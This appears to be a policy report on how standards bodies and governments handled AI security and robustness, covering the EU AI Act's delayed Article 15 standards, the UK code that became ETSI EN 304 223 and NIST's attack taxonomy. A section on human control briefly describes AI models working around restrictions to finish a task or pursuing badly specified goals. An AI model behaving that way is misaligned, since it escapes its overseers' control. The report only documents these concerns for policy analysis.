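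The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct that October. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) describes the code as voluntary guidance for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Under one of the eleven guiding principles that accompany it, developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout development, both before and after they put a system on the market, according to National Law Review. The code also covers security controls and encourages international standards, according to AGORA (2023), an archive of AI policy documents. The G7 governments were therefore leaving some of the technical work to standards bodies, whose published documents at the time dealt mostly with classifiers.

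The G7 finished its code in five months, probably in part because the code is general and not binding. General principles are also quicker to revise than standards. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the Recommendation again six months later, whereas an ISO standard may not get its first review until five years after publication. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that the 2024 revision responded to rapid technological change, especially in generative AI. The OECD's current robustness principle also calls for ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way.

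### The Queen's University Belfast review

Martinez del Rincon and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast tried to count what each group had contributed. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned their review of research and guidance on AI security. They searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for about 30 keywords, such as "poisoning attacks" and "membership inference", and kept papers from prominent journals and conferences. For other material, they used Google and Google Scholar, combining "AI security" with words such as "reports", "standards" or "tools". The review covered work from 2013, when they say the first academic paper on adversarial attacks appeared, through 2023.

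The analysis covers 415 publications selected from about 18,000. Of these, 323 (78%) were academic papers. Standards bodies produced 41 documents, about twice as many as the 20 from governments and intergovernmental bodies, and industry produced 31 reports and white papers.

Several features of the search favour that result. The Google searches included the word "standards" but not "law", "regulation" or "legislation". The team also counted standards in preparation, some of them years before publication, but left out laws in preparation, such as bills in national parliaments. Nine of the 35 standards documents in the review's tables had not yet come out, including ISO/IEC 27090. ETSI's work on tracing AI models appears twice, as an early draft and as a report from February 2024, after the window closed.

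The team included only English-language sources. This probably limited its coverage of laws more than of other documents, because ETSI, ISO and most leading computer science journals publish in English, while legislatures write in their own languages. The team mentioned three Chinese measures from 2022 and 2023, but a search in Chinese, Japanese or Korean might have found more. The team also said it did not aim to map individual countries' publications.

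The team defined security strictly, as protection of confidentiality, integrity and availability against malicious actors. That excludes safety, reliability, bias and explainability. Snow on a road sign is therefore out of scope, as are three of the four parts of the EU expert group's requirement. The team did not apply the definition consistently. Its tables include both published parts of ISO/IEC 24029, which are mostly about robustness, and a NIST study of what people think about privacy and security in smart homes. The keywords also omit "prompt injection", though they include "robustness" and "adversarial training", which would find much of the research on evasion.

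The totals also don't show who acted first, because the review's chart of publications by year covers only the academic papers. The review is better evidence of how much tested knowledge was available to standards bodies and governments. Few if any of the academic papers contained specific guidance. About 60% of the papers presented attacks by someone with complete knowledge of the model, and the team found no evaluation of a defence in real use. Standards bodies and governments mostly based their documents on literature, expert opinion and other qualitative material. They had many laboratory results but little evidence about which defences work in practice, which made it hard for them to write requirements.

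### Counts of laws, debates and policy documents

Most counts of AI legislation do not separate security or robustness from other concerns. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found no AI laws in G20 countries in 2016. By the end of 2025, the United States had passed 25 and South Korea 17. US states passed fewer than 10 such laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) explains how the G20 count works. Software searches legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", an AI system analyses the texts, and people check the results. Each law counts once, so an American law against sharing intimate images without consent, which covers deepfakes, has the same weight as South Korea's framework law for AI as a whole.

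Stanford HAI also counted witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, after ChatGPT had made generative AI widely known. The institute divided the hearings into 12 subjects, and general AI governance (113) and national security (74) had the most witnesses. None of the 12 is robustness or attacks on machine learning, so an expert on data poisoning could be counted under national security, research or general governance.

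Counts of AI mentions in parliamentary debates have the same problem. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, which covered 2011 to 2020, found that mentions of AI and machine learning were still rising in the US Congress and the British Parliament in 2020 but had fallen in Canada's. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* found that mentions in Britain peaked in 2018, partly because of a House of Lords committee's report on AI. Many politicians that year used "AI" almost as a catchphrase, in lists of exciting technologies.

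A narrower search term would not necessarily help. The British debate in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) covered chatbots that promote suicide and self-harm to children, a serious safety problem that has little to do with adversarial examples. Researchers can avoid such irrelevant matches by classifying whole speeches. Chueri and Törnberg's *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) used about 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026 to separate speeches that treat AI as a threat to workers from those that treat it as an opportunity. None of these studies classified speeches about robustness or machine learning security in this way.

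Hung and colleagues treat security and robustness as separate risks in their study of 684 US federal policy documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. Of these, 332 mentioned security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems, and 261 mentioned a lack of capability or robustness. Both were among the four most frequently mentioned of 24 risks. But only 73 of the 332 documents (22%) described clear measures on security, usually in a paragraph or more. For robustness, the figure was 71 of 261 (27%).

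These numbers are approximate. A language model classified the documents, after the researchers compared several models with human reviewers on only six texts. The robustness category includes systems that are not capable enough. Most general laws that apply to AI but were not written for it are missing. Hung and colleagues did not break the counts down by year, so readers cannot tell from them when attention began.

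The wider project behind this study suggests that the finding on security is fairly stable. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which includes more than 1,000 documents, attacks on AI systems are the most widely covered risk and robustness is third. Governance failure ranks second, but the researchers warn that their model did not interpret that category well enough for its ranking to be reliable. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, which describes an earlier round with over 950 documents, also puts security in the top three, but not robustness. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that most of the documents are American, so neither ranking is much evidence about other countries.

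### Who was first

The order depends on what counts as taking up a risk. A first mention shows that an institution knew about the problem, and a first dedicated document shows that it thought the problem deserved separate work. A binding duty is a legal obligation, while a testable requirement is specific enough for an auditor to check, whether or not it is binding. The table gives the earliest example of each among the standards and policy texts compared here.

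| Measure | Standards bodies | Governments and legislators | Who was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mention | October 2019: ETSI starts a group on securing AI | October 2016: US research plan | Governments, by three years |
| First dedicated document | December 2020: ETSI problem statement | October 2019: NIST draft taxonomy of attacks | Governments, unless NIST counts as a standards body |
| First binding duty | None, because standards are voluntary | 2022–2023: Chinese measures on particular uses of AI; July 2024: EU AI Act | Governments and legislators |
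| First testable requirement | August 2023: ISO/IEC 24029-2 | 2021: German audit criteria for AI cloud services | A government agency, though not a legislature |

The first row is the least certain, because a document that few people have read could contain an earlier mention. But that mention would have to be three years earlier to change the order. ISO and IEC first published on the subject in May 2020, after the US government, the EU's expert group and the OECD had done so.

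In the second row, whether technical bodies or governments led depends on whether NIST is grouped with ISO and ETSI or with ministries. NIST is a government agency, but it works much like a standards body and writes for the same engineers. According to the OECD's summary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy is voluntary, and NIST intends it to inform future standards.

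Standards bodies cannot impose binding duties. China's measures of 2022 and 2023 were the earliest binding rules in the Belfast review, but Martinez del Rincon and colleagues describe them as small measures on the use of AI, deepfakes and generative AI. The EU's AI Act is a clearer case because it names robustness and cybersecurity. Its date depends on whether one counts its publication in July 2024 or the start of its duties, which was August 2025 for general-purpose models and will be December 2027 for high-risk systems.

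The German criteria in the last row come from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which is unrelated to the British standards body with the same initials. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues note that the criteria can be used to evaluate the security of an AI service across its life cycle. They are voluntary and apply to cloud services, while ISO/IEC 24029-2 sets no level of robustness that a network must reach. Among the standards bodies, the earliest requirements specifically on security date from April 2025, when ETSI published TS 104 223, the technical specification that it later turned into EN 304 223.

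The common view is most accurate if "legislators" means parliaments and the measure is testable requirements. The AI Act leaves tests and thresholds for robustness to harmonised standards, and the European Parliament reports that only one of these, on quality management, had been published by October 2026. On the other measures, the early actors were often government agencies and appointed expert groups, which had read the same research as the standards committees.

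Policy also influenced the standards bodies. ETSI explicitly formed its full committee with a Commission request in mind. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 and the third part of ISO/IEC 24029 began after the Commission proposed the AI Act, but the proposal may not have caused that work, since language models were spreading in the same years and companies had their own reasons to want standards.

### Human control of advanced AI

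In 2026, policy attention turned to whether people can keep control of advanced AI. NITRD had already raised the concern in its 2016 plan, where it discussed systems that might rewrite their own software and called for research into monitoring and confining them. But few federal documents addressed it over the following years. Hung and colleagues found that only 38 of their 684 documents mentioned AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, and only 10 of those described clear measures. Another 64 mentioned a loss of human agency and autonomy, a broader category that includes people handing too many decisions to machines. Their count stops in January 2026, so it misses most of the recent change.

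Security problems tend to get a faster response. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* observes that the US government sought early access to advanced models only after reports that one could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. Human control overlaps with security when a model breaks into other computers, but the threat model differs. ISO/IEC 27090 mainly concerns capable outsiders who attack an AI system. If a model works around a restriction to finish its task, there may be no outside attacker, and the organisation needs protection from its own system. Robustness does not solve this either, because a system can perform reliably in every condition while pursuing a goal its developers specified badly, a problem NITRD listed in 2016.

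Standards bodies have followed only in part. In 2024, SC 42 published ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers how people can observe a system's state and take over from it. This is useful for a robot or a vehicle, but it is less clear how well it would work for a language model that runs many tasks at once and can write its own programs. The agent tests in the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 are no substitute, because they suit only systems with few possible outputs.

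The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity. If ISO and IEC approved a project for a new international standard on human control of such models at the end of 2026, the committee would have until the end of 2029 to reach the final approval stage, or a year longer with an extension.

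## The European Union: a legal duty that came before its standards

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but it sets no level for any of the three. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to supply the technical detail by April 2025, 16 months before the duty was to take effect. By October 2026, they had still not finished any of the standards for Article 15. The EU has postponed the duty to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

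### What Article 15 requires

Cars mostly fall outside Article 15 because vehicles have their own EU safety laws. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, these laws will eventually include matching requirements. Traffic management is a better example because the Act's high-risk uses include critical infrastructure. Suppose a toll-road company uses cameras and a classifier to detect stopped vehicles and close the lane behind them.

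The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. It must also state in the instructions how accurate the system is and by which measures.

To be robust, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it, such as a failing camera, or in its surroundings, such as fog on the motorway. A backup plan can help. If the system continues to learn in use, the provider must also limit the risk that the system's biased outputs feed back into what it learns.

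For cybersecurity, the system must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Breaking the Act's rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

Article 15 does not specify how dense the fog should be in a test, how many stopped vehicles the system may miss, or how skilled an attacker it must resist. It does task the Commission with encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods. The article's legal terms also do not match those of machine learning research neatly. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to relate the two sets of terms for people who write standards, guidelines and benchmarks.

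### Two requests and two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee for AI, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission had drafted its request for standards by December 2022 (European Commission, *Draft Standardisation Request*, 2022) and issued the final version in May 2023, over a year before the Act became law. The committee therefore had to start work from a proposal that legislators were still changing.

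The request covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the law). The deadline was April 2025, 23 months after the request. By comparison, an ISO committee has 36 months to bring a single standard to the final approval stage.

In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission about significant delays. The Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025, two months after the first deadline. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) kept the ten areas, updated the requirements to match the final Act, and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025.

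That left ten weeks, which was never realistic. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation from that September on JTC 21's work, scheduled the first mature drafts for public consultation in the last quarter of 2025. It also gave the new deadline as August 2026. This may be a mistake, or it may be the date the committee was working towards, but the Commission's decision clearly set August 2025, which the European Parliament counts as a second missed deadline.

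The revised request shows how much Article 15 leaves to the committee. Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and criteria that an assessor can verify objectively. They cannot cover every possible use of AI, but they must at least offer providers a range of technical solutions to choose from. The standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must also be coherent with one another.

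The Commission defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task, which is broader than "statistical accuracy". For example, if one in 1,000 of the toll-road system's camera images shows a stopped vehicle, a classifier that never raises the alarm is right 99.9% of the time but useless, because it misses every stopped vehicle.

The standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defined as accepted good practice and not necessarily research that is still experimental. That limit is sensible for many products, but it gives drafters less to draw on when they address attacks on machine learning, since the Belfast review found no evaluation of a defence in real use.

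### The October 2025 measures

On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, postponed any new JTC 21 project without a direct link to the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two further measures the boards adopted at a meeting on 14–16 October. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts, and if a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the usual formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

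Some experts in the working groups objected. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) mentioned their concerns but did not list them. It added that the committee's chair had prepared an implementation plan in response.

The measures have some obvious drawbacks. The working groups would receive the six drafts "for information and final comments", so most members would no longer help write them. Skipping the formal vote also means that, if a draft passed the enquiry, the committee would leave comments from that stage until the next edition. A national body could therefore support a draft, point out an error in its robustness tests, and still find the error in the published standard.

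CEN and CENELEC answered that the working groups would still see every draft, that the enquiry would stay open to everyone, and that the measures were exceptional and temporary. However, their general procedure will change in the same direction from early 2027.

According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission would also begin assessing every requested draft before the enquiry to check whether it could become a harmonised standard. This adds a step, but defects are easier to correct in a draft than in a published standard. The committee adopted a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. Concerns about openness have continued, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to act on them.

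### The first harmonised standard

prEN 18286, on quality management, was the first draft to test the new procedure. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard and "EN" a finished one.) The working group had unanimously agreed on the text on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026.

ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the draft failed because too few national members voted in favour and those that did represented too little of the weighted population. The shortcut to publication therefore did not apply. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London that March to settle the disputed ones.

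CEN and CENELEC adopted the revised standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act nearly three and a half years after the first request.

Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers that implement EN 18286 gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. This legal effect is narrower than the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything". EN 18286 covers matters such as governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The toll-road company's supplier could use the standard to show that it has a proper procedure for testing and correcting faults,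 but it would still have to show by other means that the classifier detects stopped vehicles in fog.

### The drafts for Article 15

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is the furthest along of the standards for Article 15. The working group gave the Commission a preview of the draft in autumn 2025. ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, dates the enquiry from 7 May to 6 July 2026, while DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a closing date of 15 July for Germany. The standard's scope, as given in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, lists the attacks named in Article 15.

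Another series, prEN 18229, covers accuracy and robustness. The committee has more than once changed how it divides this series into parts, so older commentary on "Part 2" may cover a different subject from the current Part 2.

| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject in November 2025 | Subject by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency |
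| 3 | – | Human oversight |
| 4 | – | Accuracy |
| 5 | – | Robustness |

In an intermediate version from March 2026, Part 3 still combined transparency with human oversight, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The five parts now match five of the ten areas in the Commission's request, which may let the Commission accept a part that is ready without waiting for the others.

The combined draft on accuracy and robustness seemed close to its enquiry at the end of January 2026, when the working group finished its review and was about to send the text to the Commission. Yet DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the German projects for Parts 4 and 5 began only on 4 August, three days before the German enquiry on Part 3, which is dated 7 August to 7 October. Accuracy and robustness therefore appear to be well behind cybersecurity and human oversight.

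All these drafts were still in development in October 2026, and so was the risk management draft, which had gone to enquiry in May. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. The robustness standard is unlikely to be ready by then, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request again.

### How missing standards delayed the law

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already had EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have started.

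The European Union gave the late standards as a reason in the text of the law. Companies faced a heavier burden than legislators had expected, because the standards meant to offer them technical solutions did not exist. The other reasons were that common specifications (a substitute for standards), guidance, and the national authorities supposed to enforce the rules were also late.

The Commission first proposed a more flexible start date. Its November 2025 proposal would have let the duties start earlier if standards and guidance were in place, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates, according to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained* (2026), a page on a compliance website. This would have avoided an unnecessary wait, but the law's start would have depended partly on a technical committee's progress, and companies could not have planned for a definite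 date. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The disadvantage is that the duties will apply in December 2027 whether or not the robustness standard exists.

The delay can also exempt systems long after it ends. A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A toll-road system first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years. This is a weakness in a security rule because attackers can improve their methods while the design stays the same.

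The Omnibus made two other changes that affect standards. First, it wrote into the AI Act an existing link with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. High-risk systems that fulfil certain conditions under that law count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so some providers can meet those requirements without relying on prEN 18282. The link does not cover accuracy or robustness. Second, the Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. These are supposed to build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, most of which the committee has not finished.

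### Why the standards are late

The Commission and the committee both attribute the delay to technical difficulty. The Commission called the subject complex and novel when it revised the request, and the committee described its standards as the first of their kind. This explanation fits robustness well. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, what disturbances the system must withstand, and where it operates. A single standard covering every sector can hardly list all the combinations, and the paper finds that the planned standards lack the detail the Commission asked for. The Joint Research Centre also accepted that a standard may not be able to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system.

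But unsettled science cannot explain the whole delay. The quality management standard also missed both deadlines, although quality management is an established discipline that does not depend on solving adversarial examples. The cybersecurity standard reached enquiry before the accuracy standard, even though new attacks constantly appear. If scientific difficulty were the main cause, the standards would probably have progressed in a different order.

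The breadth of the request better explains why everything was late at once. JTC 21 listed 37 standardisation activities in support of the Act in 2024. The standards have to work across sectors, refer to one another, and protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The committee also could not simply adopt ISO and IEC's work. The Joint Research Centre found that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, is an example. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that this standard was not fully aligned with the final Act. JTC 21 had to write its own quality management standard instead.

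The consensus rules also slowed the work. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre reported that members had often struggled to agree even on which new projects to start and what they should cover. EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how much the later votes added to the delay. The working group settled its text six months after the first deadline, and the enquiry ended three months after that, so the standard would have been at least nine months late even if it had been approved at the first attempt. The failed vote added almost six months. Most of the delay therefore arose during drafting, though drafting also requires agreement.

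The committee was short of experienced drafters rather than people. Organisations from more than 20 countries take part, but many of the experts were new to writing standards, according to the presentation to the Council of the EU. The shortage may be why the technical boards gave the six late drafts to people who were already active. Adding more experts could slow the work at first, since newcomers need help and bring more views to reconcile.

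Late guidance helps explain the Omnibus, but it is the weakest explanation for the missing standards. The Commission did not open a consultation on draft guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk until 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. A company that did not know whether the duties applied to it could hardly prepare for August, but the committee could write a robustness test without knowing exactly which companies would have to use it. The changing text of the Act before 2024 was probably a greater problem for the standards' drafters.

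The evidence points mainly to a very broad request, a short deadline and a large committee with many inexperienced members. But most of it comes from the Commission and the standards bodies, which have little reason to emphasise their own mistakes. The Commission set a ten-week deadline that the committee could not meet, and the committee had accepted the original 23-month deadline.

### What the Commission can do without standards

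Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write common specifications itself if, for example, the standards bodies deliver inadequate standards, refuse a request or miss its deadline. The missed deadlines would appear to satisfy that condition. A system that follows common specifications gains the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

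Common specifications could be quicker because they need no vote by the national standards bodies. But the Commission would still have to answer the same technical questions, such as how to test a classifier in fog and which attacks it must withstand, and it would lose some of the expertise and industry support that a committee provides. By July 2026, legislators were listing common specifications among the tools that were late.

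The Commission can also decline to cite a standard that does not satisfy the Act. It can issue guidelines, which help companies interpret the law but give no presumption of conformity. Or it can ask legislators for more time, as it did with the Omnibus.

For most providers, a missing standard creates more work and uncertainty but does not stop them from selling their systems. The difficulty is greater for some manufacturers covered by product laws that let a company assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. When the product contains a high-risk AI system, the company can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for that system, including Article 15. EN 18286 does not cover all of these requirements, so without the other standards the manufacturer would need an outside assessor.

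### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The Commission's request for standards does not cover the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must test them adversarially and protect their cybersecurity. Harmonised standards could support these duties too, but the Commission has relied on its voluntary code of practice instead of requesting any.

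The European Commission describes the code as a practical tool similar to harmonised standards, and developers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. The Omnibus confirmed that the code gives no presumption of conformity and removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through implementing acts.

Timing probably explains much of the choice. The Commission issued its request before legislators had settled the rules for general-purpose models, and those rules began to apply in August 2025, 13 months after the Act's publication. JTC 21 could not have produced a standard in that time. It was already late with the ten areas assigned to it, and a month later the technical boards stopped it from taking on unrelated projects. A code is also easier to revise as models change. The Commission could still request a standard later, and the Act treats the code as a means of showing compliance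 until a harmonised standard is available.

The two arrangements overlap when a company builds a high-risk system on another company's general-purpose model. If the toll-road supplier used such a model to interpret its camera images, it would still have to meet Article 15 for the complete system. The Joint Research Centre expects the high-risk standards to cover such systems. The standards would not impose duties on the model's developer, although the supplier may depend on that developer for information about how the model behaves under attack. The Omnibus requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the supplier needs.

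## The United Kingdom, the United States and China: government guidance that became standards

The EU passed its AI law before the standards were ready. In the United Kingdom, the United States and China, official bodies wrote guidance on AI security without a broad AI law in place. The British guidance became a European standard in about two years. The American guidance is still voluntary, although standards bodies cite it. The Chinese guidance became a national standard that regulators use to apply narrower rules on generative AI.

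### The United Kingdom: from guidelines to a European standard

In November 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, and its American counterpart, CISA, published guidelines for secure AI development. The guidelines covered design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Nineteen international partners endorsed them, according to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025).

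Britain's technology department, DSIT, used the guidelines to draft the code. The UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* proposed a voluntary code that the government would then take to a global standards body. The plan needed no legislation and would give the standards committee a finished text to start from.

The consultation ran from May to August 2024. According to the NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, officials held 12 workshops and received 123 responses, five of them from governments. The plan was supported by 80% of respondents and opposed by 11%, while 9% did not know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures are weak evidence that the details were right, because respondents chose to take part and few people object to a principle such as raising awareness of threats. The draft had 12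 principles, according to the UK government, and the final code of 31 January 2025 had 13.

ETSI's committee on securing AI finished its version of the code, the technical specification TS 104 223, on 15 April 2025, according to the project record for ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). That was 74 days after the code came out. The approval procedure for turning the specification into a European standard ran from 8 September to 8 December, when ETSI adopted EN 304 223. ETSI announced the standard in January 2026.

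National members had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw conflicting ones. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), shows that Estonia adopted it on 31 December 2025. A text by the British government thus became a national standard in an EU member state, although Britain had left the EU. The entry lists no EU directive or regulation connected with the standard, and following the standard gives companies no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

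### The 13 principles

The standard covers five phases of an AI system's life cycle. The last, end of life, was not among the four areas of the 2023 guidelines.

| Phase | Principles | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
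| Development | 5. Identify and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | Record where public training data came from |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected entities | Explain the system's limitations and possible failures |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | Log the actions of the system and its users |
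| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Delete data and configuration details securely |

These principles contain 72 numbered provisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. Most of them name the organisation responsible. In the toll-road example, the supplier of the classifier is a "developer", the toll-road company is a "system operator", and whoever controls the camera images is a "data custodian". If the supplier discovers that a certain pattern on the back of a lorry hides the lorry from the classifier, and cannot fix the problem, it must tell the toll-road company, which must pass the information on to its users. This is one of the more useful parts of the standard, because the company that can find a weakness is often not the one that suffers from it.

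### One principle from guideline to standard

Principle 2 has changed very little since the 2023 guidelines, which advised developers to design a system for security as well as functionality and performance. The code uses that phrase as the principle's title and lists nine provisions under it. The most ambitious is that developers and operators "shall" ensure that systems are built to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure".

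ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard, repeats that provision word for word. ETSI changed only one of the other eight provisions, under which organisations are now to check whether outside suppliers follow the standard rather than the code. ETSI also removed a Microsoft publication from the principle's list of further reading.

ETSI's changes to the rest of the code were also small. It kept all 72 provisions and did not change any "should" to "shall" or the reverse. It deleted the word "UK" before "consumers", and explained that developers can be "providers" under the AI Act and operators can be "deployers". It also removed the code's definition of an inference attack, although the standard still recommends that organisations consider membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the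 training data.

The committee corrected a garbled sentence about disposal but missed other errors. Both texts define "affected entities" as people and technologies that are *not* directly affected by AI systems, where the drafters presumably meant "indirectly affected". The European standard also still explains one of its categories in terms of what "the voluntary Code" expects of companies. ETSI mainly added status and a wider audience. The committee moved quickly largely because it did not have to negotiate a new text.

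### Checking conformity

The provision on withstanding attacks does not specify an attacker, an attack or an acceptable failure rate, so a toll-road supplier could choose how difficult to make its own test. ETSI left the method for evaluating and validating systems against the standard to a separate specification, TS 104 216. That specification was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British industry association techUK. An accompanying technical report, TR 104 128, gives examples of how to implement the provisions.

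Some provisions are easy to check even without TS 104 216. An assessor can see whether a company has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities or keeps an inventory of its models. The provision on withstanding attacks is much harder to verify, and perhaps to meet. The standard warns that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems even after an organisation applies controls. The NCSC wrote in a paper on adversarial attacks that weaknesses specific to machine learning often need dedicated defences that are not yet mature or widely deployed, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. Depending on how strict the assessor is, almost everyone might therefore fail this provision, or any documented effort might pass.

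The UK government (2025) also promised to update its code to mirror ETSI's standard, which ETSI had largely copied from the government. In January 2026 techUK expected the update soon.

### The United States: a taxonomy of attacks

NIST began its work with a draft report, IR 8269, which it released in October 2019 and organised by attacks, defences and consequences. It never finalised the draft and replaced it with a new series, AI 100-2. The first final edition has 2023 in its number, but NIST issued it on 4 January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on adversarial machine learning threats*. The second followed on 24 March 2025.

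More than four years passed between the 2019 draft and a final text. In that time, language models became consumer products and research on attacks grew greatly. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the second edition, reports that more than 11,000 papers on the subject appeared between 2021 and July 2024. Its authors, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, came from NIST, a university, Cisco, and the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security.

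The taxonomy takes its concepts of security, resilience and robustness from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. Congress had asked for the framework, which is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. The framework also covers fairness, privacy and other topics, so the taxonomy adds detail to only one part of it.

### How NIST sorts attacks

NIST classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Systems are either predictive, like a road-sign classifier, or generative, like a chatbot. The attacker's goal may be to compromise availability, integrity or privacy, which here includes confidentiality. For generative systems, NIST adds misuse, which means getting around restrictions on what the model may produce.

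In attacks on predictive systems, an attacker may control the training data, its labels, the model, its source code, or the inputs the model receives in use. Some attackers can only send queries and see the answers. An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from complete ("white-box") to little or none ("black-box").

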